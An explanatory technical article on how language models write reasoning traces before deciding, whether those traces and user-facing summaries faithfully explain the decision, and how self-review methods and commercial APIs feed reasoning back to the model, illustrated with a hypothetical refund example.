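# Feeding a model its own reasoning before it decides, and summarising that reasoning for users

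## What a two-pass decision is and what it means to explain one

A large language model is a program that continues text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given everything in its context: the developer's instructions, any documents, the user's message, and what the model has written so far. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again, so the model's output becomes part of its input.

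Developers exploit this by having the model write out its reasoning before it answers. A model's reasoning trace is the text it writes while working on a task, before its final answer or action. Chain-of-thought prompting, an early technique, elicited such text by putting a few worked examples in the context. Newer "reasoning models" first produce a long exploratory stretch of thinking, which may be followed by a tidier chain of thought. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) treats these as separate variables, but both are part of the trace because they come before the answer.

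The decision is the answer or action that the model finally commits to. In a two-pass decision, the model writes a reasoning trace and then produces the decision with that trace in its context. An application can have the model generate both in one continuous run, or it can stop the model after the trace and start a second pass with the trace pasted into the input. Users often see only a short summary of how the decision came about, and it is not obvious how well that summary explains the decision.

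### A late refund request

A hypothetical online shop uses a model to handle refunds. A customer whose record has the label "long-standing" requests a refund three days after the deadline.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Input (x) | Shop rules: customers may ask for a refund within 30 days of delivery; the shop may make exceptions. Customer record: long-standing. Request, sent on day 33: "I'd like to return this kettle and get my money back." |
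| Reasoning trace (r) | "The limit is 30 days and this is day 33, so the request is three days late. The rules allow exceptions. Three days is a short delay, and the customer is long-standing. An exception seems reasonable." |
| Decision (d) | Approve the refund. |
| User-facing summary (s) | "We approved your refund because your request was only three days late." |

The trace contains two considerations in the customer's favour, and the summary contains one of them. The table cannot show whether either consideration affected the approval.

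### The notation

In the table's notation, the model draws the trace r from p(r | x) and then the decision d from p(d | x, r), where the vertical bar means "given". The summary s comes last, from p(s | x, r, d). If a different model, the summariser, writes s, the last p stands for that model's probabilities.

Each of these expressions is itself a product over tokens, as *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) sets out. For a trace made of tokens r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on:

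p(r | x) = p(r₁ | x) × p(r₂ | x, r₁) × p(r₃ | x, r₁, r₂) × …

The decision has the same form, with x and all of r preceding every token. The arithmetic doesn't change when the model moves from reasoning to deciding. *CausalFlip* (2026) therefore writes the entire output as a single sequence, then splits it into reasoning steps and answer. The same formulas cover a separate second pass, as long as any instruction the application adds at that point counts as part of x.

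Because software usually samples the tokens, the same request can produce different traces on different runs. The overall chance of a decision is then an average over all the traces the model might have written, a point that *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) expresses as an integral. As a sum:

p(d | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) × p(d | x, r)

Suppose the model brings up the customer's loyalty in 60% of its traces for the kettle request and approves the refund after 90% of those. In the other 40%, it discusses only the deadline, and it approves the refund after 20% of those. The chance of a refund is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. So two customers with identical facts could get opposite decisions, each with a sensible-looking summary of its own trace, and neither customer would learn from the summary that the outcome depended partly on chance.

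### Deciding first and reasoning afterwards

The stages can also run in the opposite order. If the model is told to answer at once, it draws d from p(d | x) with no trace in the context, then writes its reasoning from p(r | x, d). (This p(d | x) need not equal the average above, since skipping the trace can change the answer.) The written reasoning cannot have caused the decision, because it did not exist yet, but it might still be accurate. The short delay may have tipped the model's internal computation towards approval, and the later text may happen to give that reason. However, because the approval is already in the context, the model is likely to write reasoning that makes the approval look sensible, whatever caused it.

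Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, points out that when a user asks a model to explain an earlier output, the explanation comes from just another execution of the model, which again predicts one token after another. A grounded account would have to draw on the parameters, activations or training data behind the original output. Sarkar argues that if the model has no access to that information, its explanation cannot reflect it. But while the earlier text remains in the same context, the model's later computation can draw on internal states from the earlier positions as well as on the words, so some information about how the output arose may be available. Whether models use it is an empirical question. Sarkar is more convincing in holding that nothing about the request for an explanation makes them use it.

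Sarkar extends the argument to prompts that ask for an answer and an explanation together. The argument is somewhat weaker when the reasoning comes first, since a trace already in the context can at least influence the answer. Lyu (2024), in *Faithful and Useful Explanations by Large Language Models*, distinguishes the two orders as "predict-then-explain" and "explain-then-predict". In the strict form of explain-then-predict, the predicting component receives only the explanation. Chain-of-thought reasoning does not meet that standard because the model can still read the original input when it answers, so Lyu places it in a mixed category.

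The order of the text is also a poor guide to the order of events inside the model. A trace that comes before the answer may still be a write-up of a conclusion that the model's internal state already favours, and some experiments suggest that models settle early. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls this "explaining" and uses "reasoning" for cases where the model derives its answer from the trace.

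### How the input can bypass the trace

The expression p(d | x, r) conditions the decision on the input x as well as the trace r. The model draws on both through attention, which lets the computation at one position use information from earlier positions. When the model writes "Approve", it can attend to the shop rules and the customer record as well as the trace. If the trace had discussed only the short delay and left out loyalty, the label "long-standing" would still be in the context and could still raise the probability of approval. Lyu observes that token-by-token generation does not force the model to reach its answer in the way the written reasoning describes. Lyu gives an example from published chain-of-thought output for a school maths problem about a man who sells lego sets to buy video games. The steps add up sums of money to $200, but the answer is 0 lego sets, a number that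 appears nowhere in the steps.

Bao and colleagues sort the possible arrangements into four:

- **Causal chain:** x shapes r, and r alone determines d.
- **Common cause:** x shapes both r and d, which have no link between them.
- **Full connection:** x shapes r, and both x and r act on d. This is what the architecture permits by default.
- **Isolation:** neither the instructions nor the trace affects d.

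To find out which arrangement a model followed on a given task, the researchers held the trace constant and altered the input. In one test, they added a wrong suggestion to the input, such as "I think the correct answer is" followed by a false answer. With GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, this cut accuracy on long additions from 78% to 23%. Accuracy still fell from 77% to 20% when the trace was a fully correct worked calculation. On maths word problems, the same kind of suggestion made practically no difference. The percentages are a poor guide to current models, but the results show that a model's answers can depend on the direct route from input to decision heavily in one task and hardly at all in another, even when that route is open in both.

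Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, build their definition of a faithful process on closing this route. In the letters used above, their condition is

p(d | x, r) = p(d | r)

which means that once the trace is fixed, changing the input makes no further difference to the decision. The input still matters, but only through its effect on the trace. To push a model towards this, they block attention from the answer tokens to the input tokens. Even then a less visible route remains. The model computed its internal states for the trace while reading the input, so those states can carry information about the input that the words of the trace do not. Two traces with exactly the same wording, one written for a long-standing customer and one for a new customer, may differ internally. Deleting the input and having the model reread the bare words would close that route too.

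As a definition of an honest explanation, the condition seems both too weak and too strict. A trace consisting of the single word "Approve" could satisfy it perfectly while explaining nothing, and Wang and colleagues themselves warn that forcing the trace alone to determine the answer can produce traces that simply give the answer away. In the other direction, a model that reasons its way to a refund and then looks up the price of the kettle in the input has broken the condition without misleading anybody. Still, the equation identifies what a reader of the trace would like to be able to assume, and an ordinary model gives no guarantee of it. (A shop could get closer by having the model score each factor and computing the decision from the scores.)

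### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the decision. It is plausible if readers find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticised researchers for conflating the two. To show why the distinction matters, they describe a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be how the program reached its prediction. They suggest that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. That seems right, because an explanation that looked like nonsense would at least put the judge on guard.

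Several natural ways of checking an explanation measure its plausibility rather than its faithfulness. One is to ask people to rate it, but Jacovi and Goldberg point out that raters who could tell how the model reached its decision would not need the explanation. A shop manager who approves of the reason "only three days late" is endorsing a refund policy and learns nothing about how the model decided. Another is to compare the explanation with the reasons a competent human would give, but a faithful account of a bad decision should include the bad reasons.

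Nor does an explanation have to be faithful to help users perform better. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words supposedly responsible for each output, but in fact highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system works.

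They also argue that it is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs, than to treat faithfulness as all or nothing. Because an explanation compresses the process it describes, it must lose something, and a determined critic can always find an input where the two diverge. The shop's one-line summary might be a decent guide to how the model treats requests that are a few days late but a hopeless one for requests that are months late.

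People can also sincerely give convincing but mistaken explanations of their own choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes the best-known demonstration, in which 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions from general theories about what usually causes a choice like theirs. If so, their explanations will be right only when the real cause is one that people would expect.

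They conceded that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and later work has found more evidence of self-knowledge. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies with 1,144 participants. When people chose between homes to rent, the weights they reported giving each feature had average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 with the weights that best fitted their actual choices. For films the figure was 0.57. Participants were also more accurate than observers who had seen all the same choices, which suggests that they knew more than an outsider could infer. A philosophical reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that the stocking study tested whether people know the causes of their decision process, whereas introspection concerns the process itself. The stocking study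 is therefore weak support for the view that people never know their own reasons. It still illustrates well how an explanation can come from general knowledge of what reasons sound like, which is relevant to language models because they are trained on a great deal of text in which people give reasons.

### Comparing the summary, the trace and the cause

Asking whether the refund summary is faithful mixes two questions, whether the summary matches the trace and whether the trace matches the cause of the decision. Lyu notes that researchers use the word in two corresponding ways. In work on text generation, a summary or translation is faithful to a source text, which anyone can consult, whereas in work on explanation, faithfulness is to the model's own mechanism, which is usually unknown.

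Someone who has both the summary and the trace can therefore compare them mostly by reading. The kettle summary omits the customer's loyalty, which the trace includes. Comparing the trace with what caused the decision takes an experiment. The shop could run the request a hundred times unchanged and a hundred times with "long-standing" deleted from the record. If approvals drop from 62 to 25, the label mattered, and the summary omitted a cause that the trace included. If approvals stay at about 62, the omission did little harm, and the trace overstated the role of loyalty.

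A good result on one comparison does not guarantee a good result on the other. A summary can reproduce every point in a trace and still misinform the customer if the trace was a rationalisation, justifying the approval with reasons that did not produce it. A careless summary can omit half the trace but happen to keep the reasons that did produce the approval.

The experiment can miss the label's influence. If the short delay and the customer's loyalty were each enough for approval, deleting the label would change nothing. If the model writes a new trace on each run, the comparison measures the label's whole effect, including its effect on the reasoning. To isolate the part that bypasses the reasoning, the shop would have to paste the same trace into every run and change only the record.

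## Ways to make a model reread its reasoning before deciding

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, called the model twice for every question. The first prompt contained the question and the words "Let's think step by step", and the model responded with its reasoning. The second prompt contained the first prompt, the reasoning and a short cue for the answer, which the model then supplied. The second call was mainly there to produce an answer in a format that a program could mark, because models of that time left their answers anywhere in free text.

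Kojima and colleagues raised the accuracy of a 175-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set of school maths problems. Both comparisons are with a model that answered immediately, so they show that writing out reasoning before the answer helps, but not that sending the reasoning back in a separate call does.

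### What a separate call can change

Suppose the shop's software stops the model at the end of the kettle trace, sends the rules, record, request and trace back in a new call, and lets the model continue. If the new input is the same sequence of tokens, the model computes the same probabilities for the next token, apart from tiny rounding differences. The model's internal states from writing the trace depend only on those tokens, so the new call rebuilds them. The decision still comes from p(d | x, r), as it would in a single run.

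A different decision must therefore come from some other change, and applications usually make several at once. They may add an instruction i, such as "check this reasoning against the shop rules", so that the decision comes from p(d | x, r, i). They may change the labels around the text. Chat models receive markers that separate the user's words from the model's own, and a trace pasted into a user's message loses the marking of the model's own thinking. They may have the model write fresh reasoning, which can go differently by chance. Or they may drop some of the earlier text. Without the customer record, for example, the model has to decide from the words of the trace and cannot look up "long-standing" for itself. (Commercial services also differ in how much reasoning they carry from one call to the next, so an application can drop the trace by accident.)

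Moving the same text from the prompt into a model's thinking can improve its answers a good deal. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking with Nothinking Calibration*, gave models two candidate answers to a maths problem and told them to verify both. They put this text either in the ordinary prompt or just after the marker that opens the model's thinking, so that it read like the start of the model's own reasoning. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 62.1% on the 2024 AIME, a US maths competition, with the text in the prompt and 71.3% with it inside the thinking. The test has only 30 problems, so these scores are noisy even when averaged over eight runs. But putting the text inside the thinking gave higher scores in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, and tied in the other.

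A model's second pass may overturn its first decision by chance, without finding anything wrong with it. In the kettle example, the model approves the refund in 62% of runs, so two independent runs will disagree 47% of the time (2 × 0.62 × 0.38). Before crediting rereading with an improvement, experimenters need to compare it with a similar amount of independent sampling, such as a majority vote over three separate runs.

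### Passing back only the previous answer

One simple variant discards the reasoning trace and keeps only the answer. In *Think Twice*, Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2025) let a model reason and answer, then sent it the question again with its previous answer and the words "please re-answer". The model wrote a new trace and a new answer, and they could repeat this for any number of rounds. In symbols, the second round draws a trace from p(r₂ | x, d₁) and a decision from p(d₂ | x, d₁, r₂), leaving out the first trace, r₁. They hoped that a model that couldn't see its earlier steps would be less likely to repeat a mistake in them.

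These are the results for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench of programming problems.

| Round | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Average accuracy | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.3% | 97.2% | 65.9% | 63.0% | 76.6% | 10,097 |
| 2 | 82.1% | 97.8% | 67.2% | 64.7% | 78.0% | 7,348 |
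| 3 | 82.8% | 97.8% | 67.5% | 65.2% | 78.3% | 6,825 |
| 4 | 83.1% | 97.7% | 68.1% | 66.0% | 78.7% | 6,550 |

Four other models went through two rounds each, and their averages all rose slightly, by 1.0 to 1.8 points. Tian and colleagues did not compare these gains with those from a majority vote over independent runs.

Wu and colleagues compared thinking twice with a majority vote over three runs, using their own wording for the second round, on six models and four sets of maths problems. Voting beat thinking twice on four of the models, by 0.2 to 0.3 points on average. Thinking twice won on the other two, by 1.2 and 2.5 points. Since it used two runs and voting used three, thinking twice was a reasonable use of compute. Its effect was erratic, though. With the second round, one 14-billion-parameter model rose from 90.0% to 93.7% on GSM8K but fell from 63.8% to 60.0% on the AIME.

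Tian and colleagues found fewer hesitation words in the second trace than in the first. On AIME problems, the average number of uses of "but" per response fell from 68 to 45, and "wait" fell from 68 to 51. They interpret this as growing confidence and clarity. However, "but" also fell from 145 to 107 on the problems that the model got wrong both times. If the shop kept only the second trace for its records, a reviewer would miss much of the hesitation, whether or not the decision had improved.

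### Thinking again when two answers disagree

An application can save compute and put fewer correct answers at risk by having the model reconsider only doubtful cases. Wu and colleagues have the model answer each question twice, once with thinking and once without, and treat disagreement as a sign of doubt. To suppress the thinking, they fill in the thinking section with a sentence saying that thinking is over. If the two answers match, the application returns that answer. Otherwise, the model starts another round of thinking, which opens with both answers and a reminder that both could be wrong.

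This beat a single run with thinking by 2.2 to 6.2 points on average, depending on the model, and the three-run majority vote by 0.8 to 3.4 points. Resampling alone therefore doesn't explain the whole improvement, at least on maths problems, where software can easily tell whether two answers match. Wu and colleagues also found that running the extra round selectively could be more accurate than always running it.

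One of their worked examples shows how a second pass can improve a decision without reliably explaining the earlier mistake. Carlos has $43 to spend on running shoes. The shop takes 20% off the price and then adds 7.5% sales tax, and the model has to find the highest original price he can afford. In the run with thinking, the model miscalculated 43 ÷ 1.075 as 39.95 and got $49.94. Without thinking, it got $50. In the extra round, it solved the problem again from scratch, got $50 and confirmed that the total came to exactly $43.

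The model then tried to explain the wrong answer. It first guessed that someone had rounded down, and later blamed a faulty subtraction that it had never written. The error was in the division, because 43 ÷ 1.075 is exactly 40. The model had removed the discount correctly, although Wu and colleagues blame that step. It could not find the error in the extra round, because its input contained the two answers without the working behind them. An application that drops the first trace should not ask the model what went wrong in it.

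Agreement is only a rough guide to correctness. On the 1,319 GSM8K problems, the 32-billion-parameter model in this experiment gave matching wrong answers 42 times, and the procedure accepted all of them. Pairing two modes helps a little. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, one run with thinking and one without gave the same wrong answer on about 54 GSM8K problems, compared with about 65 for two runs with thinking. The mixed pair also agreed on fewer correct answers, so some of this benefit comes from sending more problems to the extra round.

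### Keeping lessons from earlier attempts

If a model sees only its previous answer, it has no information about why that attempt failed, while a full trace may make the reason hard to find among thousands of tokens. *Test-time Recursive Thinking* (Zhuang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) has the model keep a short list of lessons instead. In each round, the model makes one or more attempts, each following a strategy it has proposed. It then selects the best attempt so far, compares the others with it and adds what it learned to the list, which goes into the next round's prompt. Most of the lessons are things to avoid, and on the 2025 AIME a list of these worked better than a list of things that had succeeded.

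The lessons can be specific. One programming problem asks how to turn one sequence of zeros and ones into another at the lowest total cost, where the cost of each flip depends on how many ones the sequence currently contains. For four rounds, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote programs that failed. By then its list of lessons included a warning against making all the one-to-zero flips first, and a note that temporarily flipping digits that were already correct could lower the total cost. In round five it wrote a working solution that used those temporary flips, and it kept solving the problem through round eight. Ten independent attempts without the method had all failed.

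On 203 hard LiveCodeBench problems, eight rounds with two attempts each raised the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini from 63.5% to 73.9% and of its o3 from 57.1% to 71.9%. With the same number of rounds and attempts, a method that repeatedly merges candidate solutions reached 70.4% with o4-mini and 69.7% with o3.

The subtitle, "Self-Improvement without External Feedback", overstates what the programming results show. The model writes its own tests, but a computer runs them, and the outcome gives the model information it could not get by rereading its reasoning. Without the tests, the strategies and lessons raised o4-mini's score by only 3.0 points, and running the tests added another 7.4. For o3, the corresponding gains were 4.5 and 10.3 points. Self-written tests also share the model's misunderstandings. The four failed solutions to the flipping problem had passed most of the tests the model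 wrote for them.

The maths results don't depend on running tests, but they are harder to interpret. Two large open models each reached 100% on the 2025 AIME after 64 rounds, compared with 96.7% and 93.3% for majority votes over 64 independent runs. With only 30 problems, that is a difference of one problem for one model and two for the other, and repeat runs sometimes missed a problem. A comparison with a method that keeps appending earlier answers to the context is more informative, and suggests that selecting what to feed back matters more than feeding back a lot. That method's accuracy stalled at about 93% with the full context available, whereas the list of lessons never took up more than 1.5% of the context.

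### Reasoning only when the first answer is uncertain

A model can also use its own probabilities to decide whether to reason at all. Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *StartLux-Decision*, describe a family of models that choose among listed options. The AutoThink version first reads the input and assigns a probability to each option without writing anything. If the top option has a probability of at least 0.9, that option is the decision. Otherwise the model processes the prompt again, writes a trace of up to 4,096 tokens and assigns a second set of probabilities. The final score for each option is a weighted average,

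p(final) = 0.25 × p(before reasoning) + 0.75 × p(after reasoning)

One test case is a request to export eight customer records under a legal hold. The company's policy escalates legal-hold cases to a human reviewer, but a separate sentence exempts exports of fewer than 100 records, and another rule approves small exports. The model initially gave "escalate" a probability of 0.567 and "approve" 0.408, so it wrote out its reasoning before deciding. In a 159-token trace, it went through the rules in order and found the exemption. The probability of "approve" then rose to 0.995, and the weighted average of its values before and after reasoning was 0.848. For a larger export under the same policy, the model correctly gave "escalate" 0.959 without writing a trace.

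The researchers tested the 27-billion-parameter model on 7,800 such items, whose correct answers a program can compute. The model answered 39% of them directly, with 96% accuracy. On the other 61%, its accuracy rose from 57% before reasoning to 93% in the final decision. Reasoning corrected 1,783 errors, about 19 times as many as the 94 it introduced.

StartLux built this benchmark, DecisionPivot, to include decisions that need calculation, although the researchers report that they did not use it to tune the models. The same procedure added only 2.5 points on held-out examples resembling the training data. On four of DecisionPivot's 13 task types, including spotting the effect of a changed clause, a sibling model trained to answer in one pass beat the reasoning version by more than ten points. The two models differ in training and design, so reasoning may not explain the gap, but the 57-to-93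 jump does not carry over to decisions in general. About 120 of the direct answers were also wrong but confident enough to pass the threshold, so the model never reconsidered them.

The weighted average can make a decision harder to explain. Suppose the model gives "escalate" 0.85 and "approve" 0.15 before reasoning, then 0.40 and 0.60 after it. The trace has led the model to favour approval, but the average is 0.51 for "escalate" and 0.49 for "approve", so the system escalates. A summary of the trace would then give reasons for approving, even though the system escalated. Publishing both sets of scores with the decision would at least make the conflict visible.

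The average does not always improve the decision, either. On DecisionPivot, the 9-billion-parameter model got both items right in 59.9% of matched pairs with the average, but would have reached 61.5% using only its post-reasoning probabilities. The researchers chose the weights to make the probabilities more trustworthy on held-out data, where the reasoned answers were somewhat overconfident.

### Losing correct answers

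Early evidence on self-review was discouraging. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2 on intrinsic self-correction, in which a model tries to fix its answer without outside feedback. The models struggled, and sometimes their answers got worse. A 2024 survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, concluded that self-correction works when the model gets reliable external feedback or has had large-scale fine-tuning for it.

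Newer models still have this problem. *MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials science questions, tested five models without extended thinking by having them review and revise their own answers. The review improved 233 answers and worsened 342. In 69.6% of the cases where a correct answer became wrong, the model had found fault with a valid solution. The successful reviews mostly caught wrong formulas, miscalculations and conceptual errors. The researchers note that checking a solution in this field often takes nearly as much knowledge and care as producing one.

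A little algebra helps reconcile these losses with the gains from StartLux. Let a be the share of first answers that are correct, f the share of wrong answers that the second look fixes, and b the share of correct answers that it spoils. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − a) × f − a × b

and the second look pays off only if f/b is greater than a/(1 − a). In the StartLux test, a was 0.57. From the published counts, f works out at about 87% and b at about 3.5%, so the condition holds easily. If 95% of first answers are already correct, f has to be more than 19 times b just to avoid a loss. The losses on *MatSciBench* fit this pattern: 2.6% on easy questions, 1.8% on medium ones and 1.1% on hard ones. *Test-time Recursive Thinking* shows both effects within one experiment. Of the 203 programming problems, 28% were ones that o4-mini failed at first but had solved by the eighth round, while 15% were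 ones that it solved at first and then lost.

Thresholds and disagreement checks help because they lower a among the cases that go to a second look. A developer can also try to lower b through the wording of the request. The critic prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) tells the model not to assume that the proposed answer is either correct or wrong. It also forbids the critic from writing a new answer and provides a sentence to use when there are no errors. One of the maths prompts in *Test-time Recursive Thinking* instead asks the model to fill in a section headed "Why the reference solution is wrong?" or write "N/A". That wording seems more likely to lead the model to invent faults, though the researchers did not test the heading separately.

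### Sticking to the first answer

A model that rereads its reasoning can also revise too little. *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026) examines conversations in which a user supplies the facts of a problem over several turns and the model replies after each one. By the last turn, the model has all the facts, along with its own premature conclusions. When the researchers blocked Qwen3-8B's attention to those conclusions, the model shifted toward the correct answer in the cases where it had been keeping an earlier wrong one. The early replies were therefore part of the cause of those errors, even though nobody had asked the model to be consistent.

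An earlier answer can even affect replies to other questions. In *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), researchers put a "Yes" or a "No" into the model's own previous turn and measured how this changed the odds of its next answer, which was to a different question. Only that token differed between the two conditions, so it must account for any difference in the odds. They traced the influence to a single pattern in the model's internal activity, shared by all the topics. The pattern's effect on the next answer depended on the model's size and training, so a developer cannot assume that a result for one model will hold for its successor.

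Discarding the trace does not remove this influence if the answer remains. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) gradually removed clues to the answer from prompts and found that models relied much more on an explicitly stated answer than on one implied by the reasoning. Models also tended to produce plausible reasoning for an answer they already had. This is a problem for the "please re-answer" method, which removes the steps but keeps the conclusion. The same tendency may partly explain why the second round is shorter and less hesitant. The shop could test the refund decision more cleanly by hiding both the trace and the decision, having the model decide again, and comparing the results.

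### Inheriting errors from the text fed back

Sometimes the mistake is in the material the model receives rather than in its reasoning. Applications often compress earlier work into a short note before the next call, and notes go out of date. The shop's note might still list the kettle as being with the customer when a later entry in the record shows it was returned.

*What Can't Jev Decide?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that is particularly exposed to this problem. Jev, a commercial decision model from TypeSafe AI, reads a description of the situation, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option in about 0.2 seconds, without writing any reasoning. In the test, Jev read logs of people joining and leaving projects and had to identify which projects one person belonged to at the end. It looked up any single event perfectly, but when the answer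 depended on sixteen updates mixed in with other people's entries, its accuracy was between 53% and 80%, depending on the length of the log.

Adding a correct one-line summary of the person's current projects brought accuracy to 100%. The researchers then supplied a stale summary that left out the last update, even though the full log was still there and contradicted it. When the outdated answer was an option, Jev chose it 61% to 100% of the time, depending on the condition. The rate rose with log length, from 68% at 1,000 tokens to 93% at 20,000.

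Jev's confidence was almost no help in detecting the errors it made after a stale summary. Yang and colleagues measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. AUROC was 0.83 for errors that Jev made without a summary. For errors after a stale summary it was 0.53, and in logs with just two updates it was 0.26, so Jev was typically more confident when it was wrong. A threshold like StartLux's would miss many of these errors.

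Letting a model pass questions to a stronger one did not help much either. Jev did so for 3 of its 145 wrong answers on the logs without a summary. The researchers then trained three similar open models to use such an option. These models learned to pass on 30% to 40% of the questions they got wrong on their own, but only 3% to 9% of those they got wrong because of stale summaries.

Reasoning helps a lot with stale summaries but does not fully solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B, with thinking switched on, whether a summary was correct, it rejected 95% of the stale ones. But when they left a stale summary in the input and asked the original question, its accuracy was 83%, compared with at least 96% without any summary. The model could usually detect the problem when asked but did not always do so unprompted. Yang and colleagues recommend leaving such checks to a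 model that reasons. Their results suggest also making the check a separate question that the model answers before deciding, although this rests on one reasoning model and artificial logs.

### What the extra passes cost

The methods use very different amounts of computation. Their accuracy figures come from different models and tasks, so each row of this table compares a method only with its own baseline.

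| Method | Work per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pass back the answer (Tian and colleagues, QwQ-32B) | 10,097 tokens for one round; 17,446 for two; 30,820 for four | 76.6%; 78.0%; 78.7% |
| Think again on disagreement (Wu and colleagues, 32B model, GSM8K) | One run with thinking and one without; an extra run on 6% of problems | 92.8% to 96.3% |
| Keep lessons (Zhuang, Singh and colleagues, o4-mini) | 16 attempts and 8 calls for reflection, plus running the tests | 63.5% to 73.9% |
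| Reason when uncertain (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 27B model, DecisionPivot) | 304 reasoning tokens on average | 48.0% to 86.9% of pairs with both items correct |

The accuracy gained per token falls quickly with repeated rounds. QwQ-32B's second round used about 5,000 tokens per question for each point of accuracy gained, while the third and fourth rounds together used about 19,000 per point. How often a selective method needs an extra run depends on the difficulty of the questions. The model that needed an extra run on 6% of GSM8K problems needed one on 17 of the 30 AIME problems.

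Training can also shorten the reasoning. StartLux's 9-billion-parameter model initially wrote an average of 2,494 tokens per trace on held-out questions, and more than half of its traces hit the length limit. After training that penalised very long traces, the average fell to 868 tokens, with accuracy almost unchanged. On DecisionPivot it still used 1,365 reasoning tokens per item, more than four times as many as StartLux's larger model, so the smaller model is not necessarily cheaper to run.

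Much of what a model writes in a second round repeats the first. *Scaling Up, Speeding Up* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which both rounds open by restating the same number theory problem in almost the same words. Because of this repetition, software can save time by guessing the next few tokens from earlier text and having the model check the guesses in one step, without changing the probabilities of the output. This works less well when the sampling settings make the wording more varied. A faster second round also doesn't help the shop's customer if it only repeats the reasoning of the first.

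## How commercial models carry reasoning from one call to the next

So far, the kettle example has had the customer record in the input from the start. A real shop would more likely let the model look the record up, and each lookup splits the reasoning across two calls. The shop's software calls the model through an API (application programming interface), which takes in a conversation and returns the model's next output. In the simplest arrangement, the API stores nothing between calls, so the software has to send the whole conversation each time. If the software leaves out the earlier reasoning, or the provider removes it, the model cannot reread it.

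### A refund that needs a lookup

Suppose the model has a tool for looking up orders. A tool is a function that the model can ask the shop's software to run. The refund now takes five steps:

1. The software sends the shop rules, a description of the tool and the customer's request.
2. The model writes some reasoning, r₁: "I need the delivery date and the customer's history. If the request is a few days late and the customer is long-standing, an exception is reasonable." It then outputs a tool call, c, asking for the record, and stops.
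3. The software runs the lookup and gets a result, t: delivered 33 days ago, long-standing customer.
4. The software sends everything from step 1 again, followed by r₁, c and t.
5. The model writes more reasoning, r₂, and approves the refund.

All five steps belong to one turn, which starts with the user's message and ends with the model's final reply, no matter how many API calls come in between.

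The model draws the rest of its reasoning from p(r₂ | x, r₁, c, t) if r₁ is in its context, and from p(r₂ | x, c, t) if it isn't. Without r₁, the context shows that the model asked for the record but not what it planned to do with the result. The model then has to make a new plan from the rules and the request, and this may differ from the old one. If r₁ favoured an exception, the model might start again from the 30-day limit and refuse. If it does approve, r₂ gives only the later part of the reasoning, without the reason for the lookup.

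Google Cloud's developer guide *Thought signatures* compares the returned reasoning to a "save state" from which the model can resume. OpenAI's 2025 *GPT-5 prompting guide* recommends returning the reasoning to the model so that it doesn't have to rebuild its plan after every tool call.

The published gains from returning reasoning to the model are modest. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (about May 2025), which covers o3 and o4-mini, reports an improvement of about 3% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. OpenAI gives no scores or number of runs, and it is unclear whether 3% means percentage points. For GPT-5, OpenAI reports a rise from 73.9% to 78.2% on Tau-Bench Retail, which simulates customer service for an online shop. OpenAI also switched from its older API to its newer one in that comparison, so the returned reasoning may not account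 for the whole gain. Both figures come from guides promoting the newer API, and neither is strong evidence about current models.

### Anthropic's signatures

The customer's software has to send the model's raw reasoning back to the provider with the next call, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google encrypt it to keep it private.

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, as of late 2026 the software receives each stretch of reasoning as a "thinking block" with two main fields. One is readable and contains either a summary or nothing, so the user sees a summary at most. The other, called the signature, contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The software cannot read the signature, but stores it and sends it back with the next call. Anthropic's server then decrypts it and puts the original reasoning back into the model's context. If the readable field came back empty, the server ignores anything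 the software writes there.

Within a turn that uses tools, the developer's code has to return every block complete and unchanged. It can still lose the reasoning by accident if it switches thinking on or off between a tool call and its result. The API then disables thinking for that request without reporting an error, and may remove the earlier blocks.

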